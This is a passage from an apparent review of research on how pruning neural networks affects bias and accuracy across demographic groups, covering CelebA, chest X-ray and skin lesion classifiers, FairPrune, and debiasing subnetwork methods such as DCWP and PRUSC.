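Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better accuracy to their pruning method and training schedule. Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer, even layers with few redundant weights. Iofinova and colleagues ranked all the weights in the network together, so they could remove more from layers with many redundant weights. They also trained their main models for 100 passes through the data, compared with about 16 for Hooker and colleagues.

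Neither reason is fully convincing. *Compress and Compare* also ranked weights across the whole network, and the accuracy of its pruned models still fell as low as 87.4%. Iofinova and colleagues trained some models to predict a single attribute for only 20 passes, and these too kept their accuracy when pruned. Nobody has repeated the original experiment, changing one of these choices at a time.

The single-attribute models show that joint training affects bias. Their amplification by gender was high even before pruning, at about 15 points for "Oval Face" compared with 4 for the jointly trained models. Pruning hardly changed it. At 99.5% sparsity, the jointly trained models were about as bad as the dense single-attribute ones. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that predicting many attributes forces a network to learn a richer description of the face, and that extreme pruning removes this advantage.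 If so, the low amplification at 90% sparsity may not carry over to a network trained for one task.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. Bias amplification can be calculated from the rates that Hooker and colleagues published. Women make up 93.2% of the people who are actually blond, 94.6% of those whom the dense models label blond, and 93.2% of those whom the models at 95% sparsity label blond. Amplification therefore falls from 1.4 points to about zero. In the jointly trained models of Iofinova and colleagues, amplification for blond hair rises from 2.4 points to 2.8 at the same sparsity. By this measure, pruning improved the models in Hooker and colleagues' pessimistic paper but made those in Iofinova and colleagues' optimistic one slightly worse. The improvement came mostly from wrongly labelling more men blond, which benefited nobody.

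### Rare classes and rare diseases

If pruning harms small groups because they are small, it should also harm rare classes that have nothing to do with demography. Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, tested this with 120,906 pruned models covering four architectures, eight image datasets and seven pruning methods. A regression related each class's accuracy after pruning to several factors, including sparsity, the class's accuracy before pruning, its share of the training data and the visual complexity of its images. With the other factors held constant, rarer and more complex classes had lower accuracy after pruning.

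This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of models. Each network went through 20 rounds of pruning, so many of the models are successive versions of the same one. Most of the datasets also have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so only a few can show the effect of a class being rare.

One of Paganini's experiments involved groups of people. QMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, records who wrote each digit, and its writers include high school students and employees of the US standards agency NIST. Pruning to about 98.6% sparsity, with retraining, lowered overall accuracy from about 97% to 78%. The groups lost similar amounts of accuracy, but losses varied between individual writers, one of whom saw accuracy fall from 100% to 47.7%. Writers whose digits slanted more tended to lose more, so the harm was related to handwriting style rather than group membership.

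The clearest evidence on rarity comes from a medical study, *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023). Holste, Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to recognize diseases in two collections of chest X-rays, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. The most common conditions appeared in over 70,000 training images and the rarest in fewer than 100. For each collection, they trained 30 networks and then set the smallest weights to zero. They do not mention retraining. They measured average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks X-rays that show a disease above those that do not. This measure does not depend on a cut-off, so a shift in the models' scores cannot explain the results.

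Average performance did not fall significantly until sparsity reached 60% to 65%. Performance on rare diseases fell earlier and further than performance on common ones. At 95% sparsity, the rank correlation between a disease's frequency and its relative change in precision was 0.75 in both collections, where 1 would mean that the rarer of any two diseases always lost proportionally more. Performance fell in similar ways for diseases that often occur together, so a rare disease could lose less if it often occurred with a common one.

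Holste and colleagues also picked out the 5% of X-rays on which dense and heavily pruned models disagreed most. The five rarest diseases were 3 to 15 times as common in these X-rays as in the rest. Six radiologists rated 240 X-rays, half of them from this set. They tended to find that half poorer in quality and harder to diagnose, but the differences were not statistically significant.

These results support the link between rarity and harm, but they do not extend directly to demographic groups. A rare disease is a label the network has to predict, and a heavily pruned network can keep its overall loss low by rarely predicting it, whereas the network usually does not predict membership in a demographic group. Most of the features the network uses for a small group's members may be the same ones it uses for everyone else, in which case the group's small size need not matter much.

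### Facial expressions

Stoychev and Gunes (2022), in *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, obtained different results on two datasets. They pruned small networks that recognize expressions such as anger and surprise, then trained them for two more passes through the data. On CK+, a set of photographs taken in a laboratory, the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 2.4 points in the dense model to as much as 15.6 after pruning. On RAF-DB, a larger set of photographs from the internet, the gap did not grow at any sparsity.

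Stoychev and Gunes attribute the difference in robustness to how the networks' weights were distributed. Most weights in the RAF-DB network were already close to zero, so removing 60% of the network's weights changed little. The weights in the CK+ network were more spread out, so pruning it to the same sparsity removed larger ones.

This cannot explain the gender gap on CK+, which was widest at 10% sparsity, the lightest pruning Stoychev and Gunes tried. Accuracy for women fell from 67.1% to 59.9%, while accuracy for men rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. Removing the smallest tenth of the weights is unlikely to do that, and the extra training is a more plausible cause. They also tested weight clustering, which replaces similar weights with a shared value, and again trained the model further afterward. The gap widened by a similar amount, even with 128 different values, which should change the weights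 very little. Quantization, which they applied without further training, left the gap unchanged. They did not test a dense model with the same two extra passes, which would have settled the question. The CK+ test set also contains only 37 people.

### Gaps smaller than the dense model's

Ordinary pruning has made some gaps between groups smaller than they were in the dense model, at sparsities from 10% to 95%. In most of these cases, the better-served group lost accuracy and the other group gained none. This happened with the two gaps that shrank in Hooker and colleagues' models, and with the gap on UTKFace, which Hashemizadeh and colleagues found to be three points smaller after pruning with ordinary retraining.

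RAF-DB provides the most examples. In Stoychev and Gunes's full results, the pruned model has a smaller gender gap than the dense model at all nine sparsities, although they describe pruning as having little or no effect on fairness on this dataset. The table gives four of these sparsities, with the youngest and oldest age groups for comparison. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Sparsity | Women | Men | Gender gap | Aged 0 to 3 | Aged 70 and over | Age gap |
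|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 90.0% | 70.8% | 19.2 |
| 10% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 1.4 | 82.6% | 67.4% | 15.2 |
| 60% | 82.5% | 79.8% | 2.7 | 87.0% | 73.4% | 13.6 |
| 70% | 82.4% | 80.6% | 1.8 | 87.8% | 71.2% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 0.3 | 82.3% | 67.4% | 14.9 |

At 90% sparsity the gender gap almost disappears, but accuracy falls by six points for women and nearly four for men. At 70%, men's accuracy is essentially unchanged and women's is about a point lower.

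The only promising result is for the oldest group at 60% sparsity. The dense model was least accurate for this group, whose accuracy rose by 2.6 points after pruning, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. However, the published percentages are consistent with a group of only 89 test photographs, so the gain amounts to two or three more correct answers. Accuracy for this group was below the dense model's at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90% sparsity, with no steady trend. All the pruned models came from a single dense model and received extra training that the dense model did not. This is too little evidence to show that ordinary pruning helps a worse-served group.

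Bias amplification can also happen to be near zero at one sparsity level as it shifts from positive to negative. For "Big Lips", Iofinova and colleagues measured amplification by gender of 2.4 points in the dense models, about zero at 98% sparsity and −5.5 at 99.5%. At 98%, the models applied the label less than half as often as they should have. Someone who tested only that level could have concluded that pruning had removed the bias.

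Research in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on models other than image classifiers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* reports wider gaps between groups of speakers in pruned speech recognizers, and *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports more stereotyped answers from pruned language models. For image classifiers, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of ordinary pruning without retraining, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, so a network could learn to rely on it, but colour did not predict the digit in the test images. The dense network classified 88.9% of the test images correctly. When the filters with the smallest weights were removed, accuracy fell slowly and did not exceed the dense network's at any sparsity.

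Removing the smallest weights therefore did not remove the network's reliance on colour. A spurious cue that works for 99% of the training examples probably depends on large weights, which magnitude pruning keeps. Large weights can also matter for small groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that zeroing one to three of the neurons with the largest weights or gradients sharply changed accuracy on minority groups in the training data. Magnitude alone does not show whether a weight carries a spurious cue or is needed to classify a small group, so a method that aims to narrow a gap needs another criterion for choosing what to remove.

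## Removing parameters that matter more to the better-served group

FairPrune (Wu et al., 2022) estimates how much each weight matters to each group, then sets to zero the weights that matter much more to the better-served group than to the worse-served one. It does no retraining, so it gives the clearest evidence on whether removing parameters can narrow a gap by itself. The gaps did narrow, but mainly because the network became worse for the better-served group.

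### How FairPrune scores a weight

FairPrune calculates the curvature-based saliency, ½ × h × w², separately for each group and combines the two results in one score:

score = ½ × w² × [h(worse) − β × h(better)]

Here w is the weight, h(worse) and h(better) are the curvatures of the loss for the worse-served and better-served groups, and β is a positive number that the user chooses. FairPrune removes the weights with the lowest scores. If β were zero, it would only try to spare the worse-served group. The higher β is, the more it favors removals that harm the better-served group. Wu and colleagues set out to minimize the rise in the worse-served group's loss and maximize the rise in the better-served group's loss.

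The table applies the formula to three invented weights, with β = 0.33 and groups of equal size.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of w | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Curvature, worse-served group | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Curvature, better-served group | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in loss on removal, worse-served group | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Rise in loss on removal, better-served group | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
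| Ordinary saliency | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| FairPrune score | −0.065 | 0.467 | 0.007 |

Ordinary saliency pruning would first remove weight 3, whose removal barely raises the loss, while FairPrune first removes weight 1. If the dense network's loss is 0.9 for the worse-served group and 0.5 for the better-served one, and removing weight 1 raises both to 1.0, the gap closes but both groups are worse off.

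A score is negative when the curvature for the better-served group is more than 1/β times the curvature for the other group, or about three times at β = 0.33. Among weights with negative scores, FairPrune gives priority to those whose removal does the most damage. If weight 1 had a value of 2 instead of 1, its score would drop to −0.26 and FairPrune would give it higher priority for removal, even though the damage to the worse-served group would be 0.40 instead of 0.10.

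FairPrune removes weights in rounds. In each round, it scores every weight on several hundred small batches of training images from both groups, averages the scores and removes the lowest-scoring 5% or 10% of the weights. The rounds continue until the gap reaches a target. Wu and colleagues chose β and the total share of weights to remove by trying many combinations on images held back from training. FairPrune needs group labels for the training images during pruning, but the finished network does not need them for new patients, which is useful where clinics do not record them.

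### Results on skin disease

Wu and colleagues tested the method on VGG-11, an image classifier, using two collections of skin images. Fitzpatrick-17k contains 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions and grades skin tone from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They counted types 1 to 3 as light and 4 to 6 as dark. ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in nine diagnostic categories. It does not record skin tone, so they compared women and men. The unpruned network served dark-skinned patients better on Fitzpatrick-17k and women better on ISIC 2019.

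The table compares FairPrune with the dense network and with ordinary saliency pruning at the same sparsity, 35% on Fitzpatrick-17k and 50% on ISIC 2019. Recall is the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the network's diagnoses of a condition that are correct. Both are averages over the conditions.

| | Dark skin, Fitzpatrick-17k | Light skin, Fitzpatrick-17k | Women, ISIC 2019 | Men, ISIC 2019 |
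|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, dense | 58.1% | 49.5% | 73.3% | 68.4% |
| Recall, ordinary pruning | 57.0% | 49.4% | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Recall, FairPrune | 51.9% | 47.7% | 67.4% | 67.5% |
| Precision, dense | 56.3% | 48.2% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, ordinary pruning | 55.7% | 48.8% | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| Precision, FairPrune | 56.7% | 49.6% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

On Fitzpatrick-17k, FairPrune cut the gap in average recall from 8.6 points to 4.2, but recall fell for both groups, by 6.2 points for dark-skinned patients and 1.8 for light-skinned patients. On ISIC 2019, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 0.1 because women lost 5.9 points of recall and men lost 0.9. The only improvement for a worse-served group was in precision, which rose by 1.4 points for light-skinned patients. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still fell from 47.3% to 45.9% because their recall was lower.

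Ordinary pruning removed just as many weights but barely changed the gaps in recall, so the narrowing came from FairPrune's choice of weights. But all four groups had higher recall with ordinary pruning than with FairPrune, so a hospital that had to shrink its network by this much would miss fewer cases in every group if it ignored group membership when pruning.

FairPrune's smaller gap is worth little by itself, because even an absurd method can eliminate the gap. Suppose a hospital kept the dense network for ISIC 2019 and discarded one in fifteen of its correct diagnoses for women. Recall would then be 68.4% for both women and men, which is higher than either group has with FairPrune. The hospital would have to know each patient's gender to do this, but not to use FairPrune's finished network.

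Wu and colleagues measure fairness by calculating an equal opportunity gap for each condition and combining the results. Their formula adds up the gaps, but the published figures make sense only as averages over the conditions. On ISIC 2019, the average equal opportunity gap fell from 4.97 points to 2.10 with FairPrune and rose to 5.55 with ordinary pruning. The gap in true negative rates (the share of patients without a condition whom the network correctly clears) grew from 0.61 points to 0.78 with FairPrune and stayed at 0.61 with ordinary pruning.

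On Fitzpatrick-17k, the equal opportunity gap fell only from 36.1 points to 33.0, compared with 36.0 after ordinary pruning. These gaps are much larger than the 8.6-point difference in average recall, so the dense network must have had much higher recall for light-skinned patients on some conditions and much lower recall on others. Small samples probably explain much of this, since the test set has about 3,300 images, or about 29 per condition, split between two groups. Wu and colleagues don't report variation between runs, and a three-point fall in such a noisy figure is weak evidence that their method narrows the gap.

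They also varied sparsity from 0 to 80% on Fitzpatrick-17k. Average recall fell slowly and then quickly, and so did the equal opportunity gap. The gap therefore shrank most when the network was misdiagnosing more patients overall. They recommend a lower sparsity, where neither group has yet lost much accuracy.

### Is levelling down ever worthwhile?

FairPrune narrows the gap between groups largely by making the network worse for the better-served group, which in a diagnostic tool means missing more disease. If the conditions in Fitzpatrick-17k were equally common, the network would miss 62 more cases per thousand dark-skinned patients than before pruning, and 18 more per thousand light-skinned patients. The dense network served dark-skinned patients better, the opposite of the disparity that usually worries researchers, and FairPrune removed most of that advantage.

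Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that researchers on fair machine learning do not measure or report enough to justify levelling down in practice. They propose "minimum rate constraints", which require a system to reach a set level of performance for every group. A developer must then improve results for any group below the minimum, and gains nothing by worsening them for a group above it. On ISIC 2019, for example, the dense network would meet a minimum recall of 68% for both women and men, but FairPrune's network would miss it for both.

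Philosophers have debated a more general form of the objection. People who value equality for its own sake seem committed to saying that making some people worse off and nobody better off can be an improvement in at least one respect. The usual reply is that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still wrong overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this reply is inadequate. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) challenges a principle that some philosophers think underlies the objection, roughly that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone.

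Even if these replies succeed, they show only that a smaller gap has some value, not that this value outweighs the missed diagnoses. Defenders of equal error rates can also argue that fairness is about how an institution treats people, and that a hospital wrongs the worse-served group by giving it a less reliable test, whatever the total number of errors. This argument is weaker in diagnosis than in hiring or lending, where people compete and an advantage for one group can be a disadvantage for the other. Missing a woman's melanoma does not help doctors find a man's.

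The best practical argument for FairPrune is that other ways to narrow a gap may reduce performance more. Wu and colleagues compared it with a network that has a separate classifier for each group and with two versions of adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict a patient's group from the features that the classifier extracts, and the classifier is trained to make this prediction harder while still recognizing disease. The table shows F1 for the worse-served group and the equal opportunity gap in percentage points.

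| | F1, light skin, Fitzpatrick-17k | Gap, Fitzpatrick-17k | F1, men, ISIC 2019 | Gap, ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 47.3% | 36.1 | 71.6% | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training (AdvConf) | 42.6% | 33.9 | 66.5% | 7.5 |
| Adversarial training (AdvRev) | 45.7% | 33.4 | 65.0% | 5.9 |
| Separate classifiers | 45.1% | 34.4 | 69.7% | 7.5 |
| FairPrune | 45.9% | 33.0 | 71.0% | 2.1 |

FairPrune lowered the worse-served group's F1 the least on both collections, although its lead over AdvRev on Fitzpatrick-17k is tiny. On ISIC 2019, all three alternatives lowered men's F1 and also widened the gap. These results favour FairPrune for someone who has to narrow the gap, perhaps because a regulator demands it. But the dense network has the highest F1 for both worse-served groups, so the comparison does not show that pruning helps them.

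The results for recall are almost the same. The network with separate classifiers was the only alternative that had higher recall than FairPrune for a worse-served group. On Fitzpatrick-17k, its recall for light-skinned patients was 48.0%, compared with FairPrune's 47.7%, but its precision for them was lower, at 45.5% compared with 49.6%. No method raised a worse-served group's recall above the dense network's.

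### Chest X-rays and a score that uses slopes

Unlike FairPrune's score, a score based on slopes can identify removals that should help the worse-served group. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) developed such a method in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*. It removes whole units and does no retraining.

They start with a smooth version of the equal opportunity gap:

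gap = average predicted probability of illness among ill members of group A − the same average for group B

For each unit in the network, they calculate how fast this gap changes as the unit's input rises. They remove the units that push the gap furthest in its present direction, then recalculate and repeat. After each step, they reset the cut-off for a positive diagnosis, which is the same for both groups. Of the pruned networks that stay above a chosen level of accuracy, they keep the one with the smallest gap.

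This method does not try to avoid harming the better-served group, though harm is not its aim. Suppose the average predicted probability is 80% for ill men and 70% for ill women. The gap closes if the women's average rises to 80% or the men's falls to 70%, and both outcomes count as equally good under the score. The slope is also only a local approximation, so switching a unit off may not have the predicted effect.

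Marcinkevičs and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from a hospital. One task was to recognize an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest. Earlier networks had detected a smaller share of these cases in women than in men. The other task was to recognize pneumonia, and here they compared White patients with Hispanic or Latino patients. The table gives averages over 20 random splits of the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

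| Diagnosis and groups | Network | Equal opportunity gap, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum, by sex | VGG-16 | 5 → 0 | 77% → 76% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum, by sex | ResNet-18 | 5 → 1 | 76% → 74% |
| Pneumonia, by ethnicity | VGG-16 | 14 → 9 | 73% → 71% |
| Pneumonia, by ethnicity | ResNet-18 | 14 → 11 | 73% → 70% |

Pruning almost closed the gap between women and men but slightly reduced balanced accuracy. The published results do not give the detection rate for each group, so the gap may have narrowed because the women's rate rose or because the men's rate fell.

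One of their baselines also raises doubts about how much the score contributed. They multiplied the dense network's weights by random noise several times and kept the version that did best on a combined measure of accuracy and bias. For ResNet-18, this eliminated the gap between women and men, with a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 74% for pruning. For VGG-16, it left a gap of 3 points. Part of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from trying many versions of a network and choosing the one with the smallest gap.

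The ethnic gap in pneumonia detection was harder to close. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the method may have overfitted to the roughly 1,000 images used for pruning, or that ethnicity may be harder than sex to detect in an X-ray. A technique that adjusts the finished diagnoses nearly eliminated this gap, with a balanced accuracy of 70%, but it requires each new patient's ethnicity.

The researchers' clearest example of damage from pruning comes from Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Pruning cut the demographic parity gap between women and men from 32 points to 4, but balanced accuracy fell from 82% to 56%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the original bias is this large, they advise training a new network or adjusting the predictions afterward.

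In *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 studies and found only three that tried to repair medical classifiers by pruning. Two were FairPrune and the chest X-ray method. In the third, Huang and colleagues extended the X-ray method's measure of a unit's influence and worked with brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The review also cites a benchmark in which none of ten methods for reducing unfairness, tested on nine medical datasets, outperformed the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

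### Pruning channels that respond to skin

Two methods from 2025 try to remove the parts of a network that respond to a patient's skin tone, so that its diagnosis depends on the lesion. Both retrain the network after pruning, so neither can show what pruning alone does.

*Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) uses no skin tone labels to find the parts to remove. The method assumes that a lesion fills a small part of an image and skin fills most of it. A channel that detects lesions should therefore respond strongly in a few places and weakly elsewhere, while a channel that detects skin should respond over most of the image.

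Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is, distinguishes these patterns. A channel whose response is 0.9 in 10% of the image and 0.1 in the rest has a skewness of about +2.7. If the 0.9 response covers 90% of the image instead, the skewness is about −2.7. Paxton and colleagues calculate each channel's skewness on many images and remove the channel if the median is zero or negative. They apply the same test to attention heads in ViT-B16, a transformer-based image classifier.

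The experiments used ISIC 2019 and compared light skin (types 1 to 3) with dark skin (types 4 to 6). On VGG-11, the method removed 229 channels and 16% of the parameters. After retraining, the equal opportunity gap fell from 6.7 points to 5.1, overall accuracy rose from 78% to 79%, and F1 fell from 66% to 65%. On ViT-B16, the dense network had a gap of 7.4 points, and the five pruned versions had gaps between 6.2 and 10.0. The pruned version with the smallest gap was 83% accurate, compared with 82% for the dense network.

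Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so if it rose, at least one group's accuracy rose. Paxton and colleagues do not report recall or accuracy by group, so readers cannot tell which. The gain could have gone entirely to light-skinned patients.

Retraining could also explain the change in the gap. For comparison, the researchers used SCP-FairPrune, an earlier method that removes channels whose responses differ between groups, to drop 229 channels from VGG-11 in two ways: blocking the channels' outputs and deleting the channels. If the channels were the same, both versions should have given the same diagnoses before retraining. After retraining, however, the equal opportunity gap was 5.3 points for one version and 9.4 points for the other. A difference of four points between two nearly identical procedures makes an improvement of 1.6 points hard to trust.

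Wei and Chakraborti (2025), in *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning*, change the training images as well as the network. They first recolour the skin around each lesion, leaving the lesion itself as it was. To measure skin tone, they use the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan[(L − 50) / b]

where L is the lightness of the skin and b is how yellow it is. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of 53 degrees, which counts as type 2. Darkening it to L = 60 and making it slightly yellower, with b = 20, gives 27 degrees, or type 4. During training, the recoloured images replace some of the originals, and they do so more often for skin types on which the network performs badly.

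The method prunes channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 whose responses reveal a patient's group. For each image, it measures how similar the channel's response is to its responses to other images, then calculates what share of the total similarity comes from images of the same group. The channel's score is the average of −ln(share) across images. If the responses are unrelated to group and the two groups are equally common, the share is about 0.5 and the score about 0.69. If 95% of the similarity comes from the same group, the score is 0.05, and the channel is a candidate for removal. The method scores channels for skin tone, age and gender together and adjusts the importance of each during the process. It removes 2% of the channels per round, for up to three rounds, and retrains the network after each.

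Wei and Chakraborti tested recolouring and pruning separately on ISIC 2019. Their version of the equalized odds gap is half the usual sum, so it ranges from 0 to 100 points.

| | Accuracy | Gap by skin tone | Gap by age | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.7% | 70.4 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Recolouring | 79.3% | 45.6 | 67.5 | 75.2 |
| Pruning | 73.4% | 49.3 | 47.4 | 48.3 |
| Both | 80.7% | 41.4 | 47.3 | 48.2 |

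The gaps that Wei and Chakraborti report are implausible, which casts doubt on their finding that pruning with retraining reduced all three by 20 points or more without lowering accuracy. That would be a far better result than FairPrune's. A gender gap of 75 points would mean that the network's true and false positive rates differed by an average of 75 points between men and women, while the dense network that Wu and colleagues trained on the same collection had a recall gap of about 5 points. Wei and Chakraborti also report a gender gap of 48.2 points and an accuracy of 80.7% for their full method, but 2 points and 75% when they compare it with earlier methods.

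They show accuracy by group only in a chart for the full method. They describe accuracy as high for skin types 2 to 4 and lower for type 5, but "much better than baseline model" for darker skin. If so, the worse-served group did gain, but the reason could be recolouring, which accounts for most of the rise in overall accuracy.

The data also include very few images of dark skin. Of the 10,015 images for which Wei and Chakraborti count skin types, they assign only 7 to type 4 and none to types 5 or 6, although they later report results for type 5. Recolouring meant to produce type 4 skin raised the number of type 4 images only to 104, and mostly turned type 2 skin into type 3. Paxton and colleagues used a different set of labels, but if those labels are similarly skewed, their results for dark skin also depend on very few images.

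### Features that predict race in cancer reports

These methods assume that a gap will shrink if the network loses the features that reveal a patient's group. Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, tested a version of this idea on text and found almost no effect. They used 3.5 million pathology reports on about 1.1 million patients from six US cancer registries. A neural network turned each report into 400 numerical features. One tree-based model then used these features to predict which of 70 sites the cancer was in, and another used them to predict the patient's race.

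Twelve features were among the 50 most important for both models. Shivanna and colleagues removed them and retrained the model that predicts the cancer site. This amounts to removing output units from the neural network while leaving its other parameters unchanged.

Removing the twelve features lowered the site model's accuracy by only 0.07%, although they had accounted for 40% of the total importance. The fairness measures also barely changed. Before pruning, the true positive rate differed between racial groups by an average of about 52 points, though very small groups probably inflate this figure. Removing different numbers of the shared features changed the gaps by at most 0.7 points.

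This result supports the idea that information about race was spread across many features. The twelve shared features made up only 6.5% of the importance in the race model. After their removal, four other features ranked among the top 50 for both models and made up 6.6% of the race model's importance. By this measure, the network's description of a report overlapped with race about as much as before.

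A feature that helps predict a patient's group does not necessarily cause errors for that group. A feature that helps diagnose a cancer may also help predict race because that cancer is more common in some populations, and removing the feature could make diagnosis worse without making it fairer. Shivanna and colleagues could not tell whether this applied to their twelve features, because the features are numbers with no interpretable meaning.

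Small groups were affected more than the overall gaps suggest. The F1 score changed by no more than 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients. It rose by about 2.1 points for Native patients and fell by about 6.5 points for patients in the category "other", which had about 1,100 reports in the test data. With so few reports spread over 70 cancer sites, much of that fall could be due to chance.

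## Searching for subnetworks that ignore a spurious cue

Some gaps between groups arise because a network relies on a spurious cue. Few of the men in CelebA are blond, so a network that learns hair colour from these portraits can lower its training loss by treating a masculine face as evidence against blond hair. It then misses many blond men. If the network uses separate weights for the cue, a pruning mask could remove them and keep the weights that respond to hair. The pruned network would then recognise blond men more accurately than the original did. Removing the smallest weights does not achieve this, so researchers have tried to learn the mask from data.

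### How removing a cue changes the answers

Suppose a network adds up two scores, one for hair and one for gender, and outputs "blond" if the total is above zero. The table shows how a mask that removes the gender score would affect the network's output for five invented photographs.

| | Hair score | Gender score | Answer with both scores | Answer from hair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | +2 | +3 | Blond (right) | Blond (right) |
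| Blond man | +2 | −3 | Not blond (wrong) | Blond (right) |
| Dark-haired woman | −2 | +3 | Blond (wrong) | Not blond (right) |
| Dark-haired man | −2 | −3 | Not blond (right) | Not blond (right) |
| Blond woman in poor light | −1 | +3 | Blond (right) | Not blond (wrong) |

The mask corrects the answers for the blond man and the dark-haired woman, which is a real gain, unlike FairPrune's levelling down. But it also makes the network wrong about the blond woman in poor light, because her hair looks dark and the network was right about her only because of the cue.

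Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, describe this trade-off with two quantities. One is φ, the network's reliance on the cue, which runs from 0 to 1. The other is K, which measures how much the task really depends on the cue. The error from giving up the cue is

K × (1 − φ)

As φ falls to zero, performance improves if K is low but worsens if K is high, as it is when predicting neckties from tightly cropped portraits.

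The cue must also be separable. Nahon and colleagues warn that masking units in the last hidden layer will often fail, because information about the cue can be spread across many of them. They recommend removing individual weights throughout the network instead.

### Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

To learn a mask, researchers freeze a network's weights, attach an adjustable score to each one, and train the scores until the weights that remain give a low loss. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain why this tends to preserve the cue. They analyse a simple classifier with one feature that always matches the right answer and many cues that each match it with probability p. Its training error has the ceiling

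error ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × [k + (2p − 1) × s]² / c)

Here k is the probability that the mask keeps the weight on the reliable feature. The term s sums the same probabilities for the cue weights, each multiplied by that weight's size relative to the weight on the reliable feature, and c depends only on these relative sizes. If p is 0.95, then 2p − 1 is 0.9, so keeping the cue weights lowers the ceiling. On new data where the cues are uninformative, p is 0.5 and the term with s disappears, so keeping the cue weights no longer lowers the ceiling. But nothing in the training data favored removing them.

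The remedy is to add counterexamples, which are images where the cue points to the wrong answer. With p at 0.95, a mixture of about 47% counterexamples and 53% original data makes the cues uninformative during training too. Park and colleagues' method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), approximates this without group labels:

1. Train a first network with a loss that emphasizes easy examples, so that it relies heavily on the cue. Treat the training images it gets wrong as likely counterexamples.
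2. Train the main network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
3. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, initially about 80%. Draw a random mask at each step and adjust the probabilities to lower the loss.
4. Remove the weights whose probability is 50% or less, then retrain the others.

The loss in the third step is

80 × (error on counterexamples) + (error on other images) + 0.05 × (alignment term) + (sparsity penalty)

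The network represents each image as a list of numbers in its last hidden layer. The alignment term rewards masks that make these lists similar for counterexamples and other images with the same label.

Park and colleagues tested the method on hair colour in CelebA. They compared it with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes and does no pruning.

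| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0% | 97.8% |
| JTT | 76.8% | 94.0% |
| DCWP's retraining without pruning | 67.9% | 95.9% |
| DCWP | 79.3% | 94.5% |

With the same retraining losses, worst-group accuracy was 11 points higher in the pruned network than in a dense one. DCWP beat JTT by only 2.5 points. In a test on coloured digits, most of the improvement came from giving counterexamples extra weight, which raised accuracy from 43% to 73% without any pruning. Pruning then raised it to 85%.

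The theory also predicts that a mask trained with an ordinary loss will fail. On digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, a network pruned with such a mask reached 61% accuracy after retraining, compared with 62% for the dense network and 93% for DCWP.

### PRUSC

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduced PRUSC (Pruning Spurious Correlations), which does not need group labels, even to choose its settings. It also avoids a weakness of DCWP, which has to find counterexamples among a network's mistakes, though a fully trained network may make almost none on its training data.

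PRUSC relies on the observation that a network gives similar internal descriptions to images that share a cue. When Le and colleagues sorted CelebA portraits into eight clusters by these descriptions, about 97% of the portraits in a typical cluster showed people of the same gender, although the network had learned only hair colour. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the training images into clusters by their internal descriptions.
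2. Select about 10% of the images, with equal numbers from each class. Include every image that sits in a cluster dominated by another class, such as a blond man among dark-haired men, and draw the rest evenly from the clusters.
3. Freeze the weights and train a mask on this subset.
4. Retrain the remaining weights on the same subset for a few passes.

The loss for the mask is

(classification error) + α × (sum of the keep scores) + β × (contrastive term)

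The second term encourages sparsity. For each image, the contrastive term compares its description z with the descriptions z⁺ of images from the same class but other clusters, and z⁻ of images from the same cluster:

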